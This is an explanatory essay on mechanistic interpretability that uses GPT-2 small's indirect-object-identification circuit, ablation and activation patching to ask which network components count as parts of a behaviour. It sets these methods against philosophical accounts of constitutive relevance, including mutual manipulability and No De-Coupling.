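# Which Components of a Neural Network Count as Parts of a Behaviour

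## Components, behaviours and circuits

A circuit is a set of a neural network's components, with the connections between them, that a researcher proposes as the cause of a particular behaviour. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a trained network carries out, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. A component is any piece of the network that a researcher can single out and change. A behaviour is a specified relation between a class of inputs and some measured aspect of the output, such as a preference for the correct name at the end of a certain kind of sentence.

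Even a small language model has well over a hundred components, counting only the larger ones, and nearly all of them produce some output on any given input. A circuit usually contains only a fraction of them. Researchers have to decide which components to include, and the grounds for that decision are surprisingly hard to state.

### The residual stream and the graph

Most work on circuits in language models concerns the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current ones. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. Each token position starts as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. Each layer in turn adds to that vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer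 Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, with layers exchanging information only by reading from it and adding to it.

Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position to another, while an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a block of neurons) works on each position separately. If we leave out biases and a rescaling step known as layer normalisation, layer $i$ does this:

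$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h} \Delta_h^{(i)}(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}^{(i)}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream as it enters the layer, $\Delta_h^{(i)}$ is what head $h$ adds, and $\Delta_{\text{mlp}}^{(i)}$ is what the MLP adds. The MLP comes after the heads, so it reads $x_i^{\text{mid}}$, the stream with their outputs already in it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, unroll this over all the layers, which gives the final state of the stream as one long sum:

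$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_i \sum_{h} \Delta_h^{(i)}(x_i) + \sum_i \Delta_{\text{mlp}}^{(i)}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Its sum therefore has 157 terms: the starting vector, 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

An attention head determines where to take information from and what information to move. To determine where, it computes a "query" at the current position $p$ and a "key" at each position $q$ up to and including $p$. The match between query and key determines the weight $A_{pq}$, the attention from position $p$ to position $q$. The head then multiplies the vector $x_q$ at each of these positions by the fixed matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, and adds the weighted sum to the stream, so its output at position $p$ is $\sum_q A_{pq} W_O W_V x_q$.

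The long sum looks flat, but each term depends on the stream as the earlier components left it. Where a component computes $f(a+b)$, Chen and colleagues draw one edge from $a$ to $f$ and another from $b$ to $f$. Doing this everywhere turns the model into a graph without loops, with the components as its nodes. A head receives edges from everything in earlier layers, an MLP also receives them from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives them from every component. For GPT-2 small that comes to 11,611 edges, or 32,491 if one counts a head's query, key and value inputs separately. (The edge counts and percentages that Chen and colleagues report fit the larger figure.)

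Every head is in this graph, so a circuit has to be something narrower. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, define it as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, which leaves open what "responsible" means. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define it operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. They acknowledge that what counts as a circuit then depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures the recovery.

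### Mary and John

The standard example also comes from Wang and colleagues. An English speaker will probably continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", and so does GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification. They generated test sentences from 15 templates, filled in random names, places and objects, and used both orders of the two names in the opening clause.

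The main measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 means that the right name gets about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, presumably because words such as "the" also fit after "gave a drink to". The logit difference excludes those other words by design. It also doesn't change when a component raises the logits of both names equally because it helps predict that some name comes next.

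The logit difference also fits the residual stream neatly. Apart from the last normalisation, each logit is the dot product of the final stream with a fixed vector $u$ for that token. So the difference breaks up along the same lines as the long sum, with $\Delta_c$ for the term that component $c$ contributes:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot x_{\text{final}} = \sum_c (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot \Delta_c$$

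Each of the 157 terms contributes directly to the result, and its contribution may be positive, negative or close to zero. A head can also affect the result indirectly, by changing what later heads do. Finding these indirect effects requires intervening on the network, because the direct contributions don't show them.

### Ablation and patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative and seeing what happens to the behaviour. Zero, the obvious replacement, is not a very good one because later components may rely on the component's average output as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used averages instead. They took each average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. This removes whatever varies with the names and keeps whatever stays constant. Resample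 ablation instead uses the component's output on some other input.

Activation patching also takes its replacement from another run of the model, but the researcher picks that run to differ in a known way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a simple case. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one component's output with the saved one. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched output carries some information about which landmark the sentence names.

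The components we find depend on which other sentence we patch from. If we patch from "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead, the landmark stays the same and the language changes, so we find the components that deal with language. Zeroing a component doesn't separate these effects, because the sentence is in English, is about the Colosseum and states a location, and damage to any of these could spoil the answer.

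Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability, put both techniques under one formula, the indirect effect of a component:

$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

Here $m$ is the measure (say, the logit difference), $x$ is the input, $z_1$ is the value the component takes by itself, and $z_2$ is the value the researcher sets it to. Ablation and patching differ only in where $z_2$ comes from. The effect of a head is therefore always relative to some replacement, and two people who choose different replacements can get different answers for the same head without either making a mistake.

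### The 2022 circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affected the logit difference, then for heads that fed into those, and so on. They ended up with 26 of the 144 heads, grouped into seven classes. In the labels below, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
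| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that "John" came just before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that record to signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final word, pick up the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
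| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Take over the copying if someone ablates the name movers |

The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

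The evidence for the name movers is good, mainly because it does not rely on ablation alone. "Interpretability in the Wild" took the residual stream at a name's position, passed it through a head's fixed matrices as though the head were attending only to that name, and checked which tokens the result favoured. For each of the three name movers, the input name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, against less than 20% for an average head. This suggests that these heads copy names, but it does not explain how they come to attend to the right one.

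The S-inhibition heads output two signals, one about which name occurred twice and one about where that name first appeared. Patching in outputs from altered sentences separates the two. Scrambling the name's identity lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the position signal while leaving the identity alone lowered it to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Position therefore matters more than identity, which one would not guess from the task.

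Other parts of the account are less complete. The authors say that they skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and that they did not investigate how the induction heads produce a position signal. They also left the MLPs out of the circuit, since only attention heads can move a name between positions. Yet when they ablated the first MLP, the logit difference changed sign. Ablating any one of the other eleven had little effect, but ablating all eleven together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. So the behaviour needs more than the 26 heads, which are the attention heads that the authors could trace.

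GPT-2 small was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022, and this circuit is best read as a historical starting point. Researchers still return to it, partly for convenience. Chen and colleagues report their main results on GPT-2 because it is the only model that all the earlier circuit-finding methods support. Some retests have found problems with the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite one study in which it fails on some harmless inputs and another in which circuits traced prompt by prompt fall into several families, and they warn against speaking of "the" circuit for a task. Chen and colleagues find nearly separate sets of edges that can each perform the task.

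Even the reported success rate varies. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at 79.7%, while Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%. The two figures probably measure different things, since it is easier for the correct name to score higher than "John" than to be the model's first choice among all tokens.

### What would make a head a part

All of this assumes that the attention head is the natural unit. Two facts about how networks store information weaken that assumption.

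A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in the space of its internal values. In superposition, a network represents more features than this space has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced superposition in small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The feature directions in these networks are not fully at right angles, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others.

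A distributed representation encodes one piece of information jointly across many components. In *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Bau (2024) contrasts this with a local representation, in which a single neuron corresponds to a single variable. Distributed representation is an old idea in neuroscience and AI, and Olah (2023) suggests in *Distributed Representations* that it contains two different ideas, composition and superposition.

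Even if heads are good units, a head that does nothing to tell Mary from John can still change the output when we remove it. Suppose a head writes almost the same vector into the residual stream on every sentence, whatever its names or topic. It belongs to the graph, like every other head. Later heads rely on that vector, so setting it to zero disrupts them and lowers the logit difference. Replacing the vector with its average barely changes the output, because the head was already writing something close to that average.

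If we go by structure, this head counts as part of the behaviour, but so do all 144 heads. If we go by causal effect, it counts when we zero its output but not when we replace its output with its average. Most people would want to count the name movers and exclude this head whichever ablation they used, which requires a stricter definition of a part.

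## What it can mean to be part of a behaviour

Researchers and philosophers give three main answers to what makes a component part of a behaviour. Under structural inclusion, the component only has to lie inside the network, or the subgraph, that carries out the computation. Under causal contribution, changing the component has to change the behaviour. Under constitutive relevance, a term from the philosophy of science, the component has to be a part of the phenomenon whose activity helps make up the behaviour.

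Structural inclusion counts every head as part of the behaviour. Causal contribution is a better criterion because it excludes heads whose removal makes no difference. But it misses a head if another head compensates when it is removed, as the backup name movers do. It also includes anything the network needs in order to run, even the computer's power supply, since cutting the power changes the model's preference for "Mary". Constitutive relevance is meant to include the backup heads and exclude the power supply. Philosophers disagree about whether it should also exclude the head that writes the same vector on every sentence.

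Interpretability researchers' definitions don't settle which components count as parts of a behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit as a subset of the computational graph that can fully recreate the model's input-output behaviour on its own. This condition applies to the whole set, so a set that includes fifty idle heads could also meet it. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes a narrower usage, in which an explanation has to trace a complete causal pathway from the model's inputs to its outputs. The idea of mechanistic explanation comes from biology and neuroscience. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes such an explanation as identifying the parts, their causal interactions, and the organisation through which they give rise to the phenomenon.

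### Mutual manipulability

The philosopher Carl Craver gave the best-known account of constitutive relevance in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. He started from what neuroscientists do. In a bottom-up experiment they stimulate or inhibit a part and watch what the whole does. In a top-down experiment they get the whole to do something and record from the part. Craver proposed that a part is relevant if both kinds of manipulation work, and irrelevant if neither does. He called this mutual manipulability. With $B$ for "changing the part changes the whole", $T$ for "changing the whole changes the part" and $R$ for "the part is constitutively relevant", the two rules are:

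$$B \wedge T \Rightarrow R \qquad\qquad \neg B \wedge \neg T \Rightarrow \neg R$$

The rules as written don't cover something that passes one test and fails the other. Craver's own example of a non-component is such a case. Blood flow in the brain rises when people perform a cognitive task, but preventing the rise doesn't stop them performing it. Craver therefore ruled blood flow out as a component, although it fails only the bottom-up test. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, point to passages like this one as evidence that Craver needed a criterion that is necessary as well as sufficient. Craver maintains that he only ever offered a sufficient one.

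The more damaging objection concerns the top-down half. Craver required both manipulations to be ideal interventions, a notion he took from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention on one thing, made to find its effect on another, may affect the second only through the first. In 2016 Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way to find its effect on its parts. If the whole can't change without some change in its parts, then whatever changes the whole also directly changes at least one part. The change can't reach the part through the whole, because both sides of this debate agree that wholes don't cause their own parts. David Lewis's example was that speaking a whole sentence does not cause one to speak its first half.

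GPT-2 small has the same problem. Suppose we want to switch its preference from "Mary" to "John" and see how name mover head 9.9 responds. We can't set the preference first and let it act on the head, because the heads and the other components jointly produce the preference.

### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver, Glennan and Povich answered the objection in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021) by redescribing the experiments. They treat a phenomenon as a process with an input and an output. A top-down experiment then sets the input, which is an ordinary cause, and records what happens later in the process, rather than acting on the whole.

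Their main example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. The touch is the input, the reversal is the output, and a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML fires in between. To establish that a component is constitutively relevant, they hold, four conditions are jointly sufficient:

1. **Inhibition.** When an experimenter starts the input but prevents or inhibits the component's activity, the output changes or fails to appear.
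2. **Stimulation.** When an experimenter stimulates the component, the output appears.
3. **Recording.** When an experimenter starts the input and the output appears, the component's activity appears too.
4. **Matching.** The activity in the inhibition and stimulation experiments is of the same kind as the activity in the recording experiment, and falls in an overlapping range.

Two examples show why matching is needed. Suppose that a touch makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and that an experimenter then makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron with a steady train of 80 spikes a second. The experiment doesn't show that the bursts do anything, even though both the touch and the steady train could be described as "activating" the neuron. The amount of activity matters too. Touching the head makes ALML fire faster, and extreme overstimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing the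 worm with a hair can't. Each causal link is real, but they involve different firing rates, so they don't form a causal chain from touch to the neuron's death.

Craver and colleagues also claim that a component is constitutively relevant when it lies causally between the input and the output, meaning that the input helps produce the component's activity and that activity helps produce the output. They call this causal betweenness, and they take the experiments to be evidence for it.

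### The four conditions in a network

Each condition has a fairly direct counterpart in a language model.

| Condition | In the worm | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Touch the head with the neuron silenced | Run the Mary-and-John sentence with a head ablated, and see whether the logit difference falls |
| Stimulation | Excite the neuron without a touch | Run a sentence with three unrelated names, restore the head's output from the original sentence, and see whether the preference for "Mary" returns |
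| Recording | Touch the head and record from the neuron while the worm reverses | Run the original sentence and record the head while the model prefers "Mary" |
| Matching | Use firing patterns that a touch actually causes | Set the head only to values it takes on real sentences |

A neuron can be silent, but an attention head writes something on every sentence, so recording that it is active doesn't show that it is part of a behaviour. The recording must show that the head's output differs between sentences where the behaviour occurs and control sentences. The head that always writes the same vector fails this test. Zeroing that head doesn't provide valid evidence either, because zero is far outside the range of values its output takes.

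Stimulation is harder to carry over, because restoring one head will rarely bring back the whole preference. It might recover a fifth of the logit difference, for example. Craver and colleagues state their conditions mostly for components and outputs that are either on or off, and refer to the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the general case. His methods can measure how much of an effect passes through a component, but they don't determine how much is enough for the component to count as part of the behaviour.

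It is also unclear what counts as matching an activity in a network. Craver and colleagues say they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind. Superposition makes this a practical problem, because one neuron can reach the same activation for two unrelated features. An experimenter could then match the number exactly without matching the activity. An attention head's output is a vector with hundreds of entries, and each entry can be within its usual range even though no real sentence produces that combination. Copying the whole vector from a real run avoids this problem, at least within the head, but the copied vector may not fit the activations in the rest of the network.

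### Three readings of "between"

Baumgartner and Casini think the 2021 account gives up what made constitutive relevance interesting. It was supposed to be a relation other than causation, but the new account identifies parts by finding causes that lie between other causes. The four conditions are also only sufficient, so failing to meet them doesn't show that something is not a part. Finally, Baumgartner and Casini identify three possible meanings of "causally between" and find a problem with each.

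**A path.** On the simplest reading, a component is between the input and the output if it lies on a causal path from one to the other. The four conditions establish this, but two would be enough. Recording shows that the input affects the component, and either inhibition or stimulation shows that the component affects the output, so matching is unnecessary.

For a transformer the trouble with this reading is that almost everything passes. In GPT-2 small's graph every head and every MLP is connected to both the input and the output, and we can even count the paths. At each layer a path can go through one of the 12 heads or skip them all, which makes 13 options, and then go through the MLP or skip it, which makes two more. Over 12 layers that gives

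$$(13 \times 2)^{12} = 26^{12} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{16}$$

paths from input to output, and no component lies on none of them. An edge doesn't guarantee a causal effect, since a head could in principle write a vector that nothing later responds to. But with continuous values and this many connections, an effect of exactly zero would be a rare accident. The path reading excludes a little more if we treat a head at one word as separate from the same head at another. What a last-layer head writes at "store" can't reach the prediction after "to", because no attention layer remains to carry it there. Otherwise, being on a path is hardly stricter than being in the network.

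On a stricter reading, a component is part of a behaviour only if it is part of a **process** in which influence travels from the input through the component to the output. This can fail even when the input affects the component and the component affects the output. For example, finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below some threshold makes hair grow, but if the drug can't push testosterone below that threshold, it has no influence on the hair. Matching seems meant to exclude such cases, but Baumgartner and Casini constructed a case in which all four conditions hold and no influence passes through the component.

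In simplified notation, let $i$ be the input, $c$ the component, $w$ a second route and $o$ the output, each either 0 or 1. The second route always copies the input, so $w = i$. How $c$ and $o$ are determined depends on which of three background conditions holds.

| Background | The component | The output | What an experimenter finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $c = 1$ | $o = w \times c$ | Inhibition succeeds: with the input on, forcing $c$ to 0 turns the output off |
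| 2 | $c = 0$ | $o = c$ | Stimulation succeeds: forcing $c$ to 1 turns the output on |
| 3 | $c = i$ | $o = w$ | Recording succeeds: with the input on, the component and the output are both on |

Matching also holds, because the values of $c$ are the same in all the experiments. But the input affects the component only in background 3, while the output depends on the component in backgrounds 1 and 2 but not in 3. All of the input's influence on the output therefore goes through the second route.

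This example is contrived, but the mistake is easy to make with a language model. Everything in the prompt apart from the names is background. A researcher who ablates a head on one sentence template, restores it on another and records it on a third could collect evidence that the head is part of the behaviour, even if no information about the names ever passes through it.

Baumgartner and Casini recommend a standard remedy: keep the background stable, hold the second route fixed, vary the input and see whether the output still changes. Activation patching comes close to doing this in a single step, by copying the component's value from a run with the input on into a run with the input off. In backgrounds 1 and 2 the value is the same in both runs, so the patch changes nothing. In background 3 the value differs, but the output doesn't depend on it. The measured effect is therefore zero in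 all three backgrounds, which is correct. Matching also requires no extra step, since the patched value is one that the component takes by itself. But this only works if both runs share a background. Copying $c = 1$ from background 1 into background 2 turns the output on and makes the component look like a part. Patching in both directions is also worthwhile, because a component that works only together with another route will show no effect when patched into a run where that route is off.

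**A modulator.** The third reading is meant to cover an example from Craver and colleagues, the bottom bracket of a bicycle. The bracket is the fixed housing in which the spindle between the pedals turns. Pedalling can't move the bike without it, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and nobody can move the bike by stimulating it. The bracket is a standing condition, something the behaviour needs but that doesn't vary with the input. Craver and colleagues still count it as a part, because it belongs to an event that happens between the pedalling and the moving.

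Baumgartner and Casini consider this incoherent, because something the input doesn't affect can't be causally between the input and anything else. They consider relaxing the thesis to include standing conditions, but then gravity, oxygen and mild weather would become parts of cycling. Counting only the standing conditions that are parts of the bicycle would exclude these, but the 2021 account can't easily add that restriction, because it defines a phenomenon by its input and output and no longer requires the parts to belong to a whole object.

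The restriction would be easier to apply to a neural network, which has a definite boundary. It would exclude gravity and the power supply, but it would include the head with the constant output and every fixed bias that the computation relies on. The list of parts would again include nearly everything in the network.

### No De-Coupling

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory, which they first published in 2017, makes the failure of mutual manipulability into a definition. If nobody can change a phenomenon without also changing one of its parts, then that unbreakable connection may be what being a part consists in. They call the theory No De-Coupling. A component is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if, and only if, it belongs to some set of components that meets four conditions:

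- **Parthood.** What the components in the set do takes place within the space and time that the phenomenon occupies.
- **Coupling.** Every cause of the phenomenon among the variables under study is also a cause of at least one component in the set.
- **Minimality.** No component can be dropped from the set without breaking the coupling.
- **No de-coupling.** The coupling survives however many further variables the researchers add.

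This makes constitution a non-causal relation. Because the conditions are both necessary and sufficient, they can be used to show either that components constitute the phenomenon or that they don't. But no experiment can complete the proof, because the last condition covers every cause anyone might think of. Researchers can only keep trying to change the phenomenon without changing the set of components, and grow more confident as they fail. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, describe the conclusion as an inference to the best explanation. We accept that the components constitute the phenomenon because this would explain why nobody can separate the two.

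To apply the test to a network, we look for a way to change the behaviour without changing any head in the proposed circuit. If one exists, the circuit is incomplete. The test is useful, but if we apply the definition literally, every head and every MLP counts as a part. For example, the behaviour might be the logit difference, which is a sum of 157 terms. If we leave aside the final normalisation and the fixed vectors that read off the logits, the sum can't change unless at least one term changes, so the 157 terms are coupled to it. The set is also minimal, because if we dropped a term, an experimenter could change the logit difference through that term alone.

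The result changes if we count only changes to the prompt as causes. The constant head's term then never varies, and the other 156 terms reflect every change without it, so minimality removes the constant head. Whether this head is a part therefore depends on whether "every cause" includes changes an experimenter makes inside the network.

### Two kidneys and a bottom bracket

Craver and colleagues used the bracket to show that their conditions don't identify every part. Their other example was the kidneys. A person has two, and both help regulate the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood. If a surgeon removes one, the other usually makes up for it, so the inhibition experiment shows no effect.

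| Criterion | One of two kidneys | Bottom bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual manipulability | No verdict | No verdict |
| The four matched conditions | No verdict | No verdict |
| Causal betweenness, as Craver and colleagues apply it | A part | A part |
| Influence along a whole route (the process reading) | A part | Not a part |
| No De-Coupling | A part | Not a part |

Everyone who reaches a verdict on the kidney agrees that it is a part. Researchers can show this with a simple experiment in which they hold the other kidney's activity fixed, vary the input, and see whether this one makes a difference. The equivalent in a network is to ablate or freeze one head before testing the head that duplicates it. Under No De-Coupling, both kidneys are parts, but they may belong to different minimal sets. The same may be true of components in rival circuits for one task.

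The backup name movers differ slightly from a pair of kidneys, which normally work at the same time. A backup head does much of its copying only after someone has ablated the name movers. Craver and colleagues define betweenness for particular events, so a backup head that contributes nothing on a given run is presumably not between the input and the output on that run. It becomes a part when the name movers fail. Such a head is needed to explain why GPT-2 small still chooses "Mary" after damage, but not to explain how it normally does so.

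The accounts differ over the bracket, which is the bicycle's counterpart to the constant head. Craver's own view has changed. In 2007 he excluded background conditions from the mechanism, even necessary ones such as a beating heart during a memory test, but the 2021 paper counts the bracket as a part. In practice, whether to include the head depends on what the explanation is for. A head that never responds to the names can be left out of an explanation of how the model tells Mary from John without losing anything, but a small working copy of the network will fail without that head's average output.

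Later work has mostly taken up the complaint that matched experiments turn constitution into causation. In *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, Şerban (2026) agrees that the 2021 account reduces constitutive relations to causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third. Şerban argues that the account escapes the original incoherence by removing what was distinctive about constitution. Craver and colleagues had already accepted the comparison with mediation in 2021 and regarded it as a point in their favour. In *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, Aizawa asks whether the four conditions are meant to describe what scientists do or are only jointly sufficient.

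The reduction seems mostly welcome for work on circuits, because researchers can measure mediation by patching a component and computing its indirect effect. However, they lose a principled way to say that a component with a small indirect effect is not part of the behaviour.

### Changing the input and changing the relation

Baumgartner and Casini raise another difficulty, which is unusually easy to see in a network. If the phenomenon is the relation between input and output, setting the input is not the same as changing the phenomenon. Tapping a worm on the head supplies an input, but changing how the worm responds to taps would require something like rewiring its brain.

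In the same way, if we rewrite the sentence so that Mary gives the drink, the right answer becomes "John", but GPT-2 small still follows the rule of preferring the name that occurs once. Making it prefer the name that occurs twice requires changing the network's weights, normally by further training.

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, did both to GPT-2 small. First they trained it further on correct sentences of the Mary-and-John kind, which strengthened the existing relation. The average logit difference rose to 11.56 after three passes through the data and to 26.83 after a hundred. Most of the gain came from the heads of the original circuit doing the same jobs more strongly. After three passes, heads new to the circuit supplied only 2.2 of the 11.5 points. Head 10.10, previously a backup, became an ordinary name mover, and its direct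 contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Oddly, the negative name movers also grew stronger, although they push against the right answer.

Chhabra and colleagues then trained the original model on sentences that end with the repeated name, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes through the data, the average logit difference had gone from 3.55 to −11.06. Name mover 9.9 now raised the repeated name's logit and lowered the other name's. The negative name mover 11.10 had also reversed, and now lowered the repeated name's logit. Ablating the S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect. When they retrained this model on correct sentences, the old mechanisms came back, somewhat stronger than before.

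Their study comes about as close as anyone can to the top-down experiment of 2007, in which one changes the whole and sees which parts change with it. It also illustrates well why Baumgartner and Gebharter thought that experiment impossible. Training altered the weights, which then produced the new relation, rather than altering the relation first and the heads afterwards.

The result gives some support to the original circuit, because the heads that Wang and colleagues named in 2022 changed when the behaviour did, as No De-Coupling would lead us to expect. The support is limited because Chhabra and colleagues concentrated on heads already in the circuit, so they were more likely to find changes there. They also ran a broader check, in which they copied each head's attention pattern from the retrained model into the original. The largest effects again came mainly from the known heads, along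 with a few others. They found similar results in a second circuit, for comparing numbers, but in the same small model.

### Relevance, role and organisation

Heads 9.9 and 11.10 mattered both before and after the corrupted training, but the direction of each head's effect reversed. A list of the heads that make a difference would include them both times and not show the change. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate three claims that such a list combines. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. A mechanism's organisation is how these roles depend on one another.

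Removing a component can give a misleading measure of how much it contributes to a behaviour. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down immediately. When they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. On one interpretation, the sudden silencing disturbs the circuits downstream and so makes the region look more essential than it is. Ablating an attention head can make it look less essential than it is, because later heads partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. In both cases, the experimenter measures the component's own contribution together with the rest of the system's reaction to losing it.

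Hu and colleagues advise researchers who want to establish a component's role, and not just its relevance, to state the proposed operation first and then work out where else it should have an effect, which quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same. For example, if the S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from "John", then disabling them should not only lower the logit difference but also raise the name movers' attention to "John", without affecting the duplicate token heads in the early layers.

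Finding out how components are organised requires experiments on several of them at once. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that plan a movement and then have to wait before making it. During the wait, activity in a region on each side of the brain predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the wait. So either side can hold the plan, and each can restore the other. No experiment on one side alone would have revealed this. Similarly, experiments on single attention heads would not reveal that two heads can stand in for each other.

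In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) make organisation the main aim, arguing that researchers should study large networks as biologists study organisms. This means breaking a behaviour into sub-functions, locating what performs each one, and putting the pieces back together. Their case study is a group of curve-detecting neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues traced this group across five layers and about 50,000 parameters. The early neurons detect simple edges and textures, later ones combine these into lines, and the last ones combine lines into curves. Olah and colleagues also tested whether the neurons instead recognised particular curved objects, and found that they responded to curves whatever the colour or fill.

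In the last step, which is unusual, a member of the team set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, following the structure the team had described, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test that a false account would probably have failed. It is stronger evidence than an ablation, because the description had to be complete enough to build from. It shows that this design is enough to detect curves, but it does not rule out that other neurons in InceptionV1 also contribute.

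Kästner and Crook count any structure that serves a function as a component, including a representation spread over many neurons, so the parts need not be individual neurons or heads. Training determines which structures serve a function. Some critics object that networks don't divide into pieces with separate jobs. Kästner and Crook reply that this is a matter of degree and has to be investigated for each network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and question whether a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain. If networks are similar, a head could be a part in one good explanation of a behaviour and not appear in another, where the parts are features spread across several heads.

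## Specifying the behaviour and its inputs

Whether a head is part of a behaviour depends on how the behaviour is defined, and a name such as "indirect object identification" alone does not define it. Williams and colleagues point out that the search for a mechanism typically starts with characterising the phenomenon. For a language model, this means choosing a set of prompts, a contrasting prompt for each, and a measure of the output. Changing any of these can change which components qualify.

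Even a simple behaviour is easy to misdescribe. In the Mary-and-John sentences, Mary is both the indirect object and the name that occurs only once. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote variants that separate the two. In one, an extra sentence has Mary talking on the phone before John gives the drink. Both names now occur twice, so looking for the unrepeated name doesn't help. GPT-2 small got 68.4% of these sentences right, against about 99% of the ordinary ones, while two models of seven and eight billion parameters got nearly all of the variant sentences right. Another variant ends "John was given drink by". The right answer is still "Mary", but she is now the giver, not the indirect object, and GPT-2 small got 94.8% of these right. Its behaviour therefore seems closer to "prefer the name that occurs once" than to identifying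 indirect objects, though that rule doesn't seem to explain all of it, since the model still got 68.4% right when both names occurred twice.

### What the contrast leaves out

If a component outputs the same thing on the original prompt and on the contrasting one, then $z_1 = z_2$ in the formula for the indirect effect, and patching shows no effect however much the behaviour depends on that component. A contrast can therefore only expose components that respond to whatever differs between the two prompts. Here are three contrasts for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

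| Contrast | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the names: "When John and Mary …, Mary gave a drink to" | Which name repeats, and the right answer | One name repeats, and it is the second name in the opening clause |
| Replace all three: "When Anna and Tom …, Lucy gave a drink to" | The names, and whether any of them repeats | The wording around the names |
| Replace only the last: "When Mary and John …, Lucy gave a drink to" | Whether a name repeats | The wording, and both names in the opening clause |

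Swapping the names should clearly expose the name movers, because they copy "John" instead of "Mary". It should mostly miss the duplicate token heads, because their signal, that a name has occurred before and where, is the same in both sentences. The S-inhibition heads should show only a modest effect, because the swap changes only the identity signal they pass on, which matters less than the position signal.

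If we replace all three names, no name repeats. The duplicate token heads then have no repeat to detect, and the S-inhibition heads receive no signal from them, so both should show up as parts of the behaviour, along with the name movers. Wang and colleagues didn't average over their main dataset when they ablated heads, because a name repeats in every sentence there and the average would have preserved that information.

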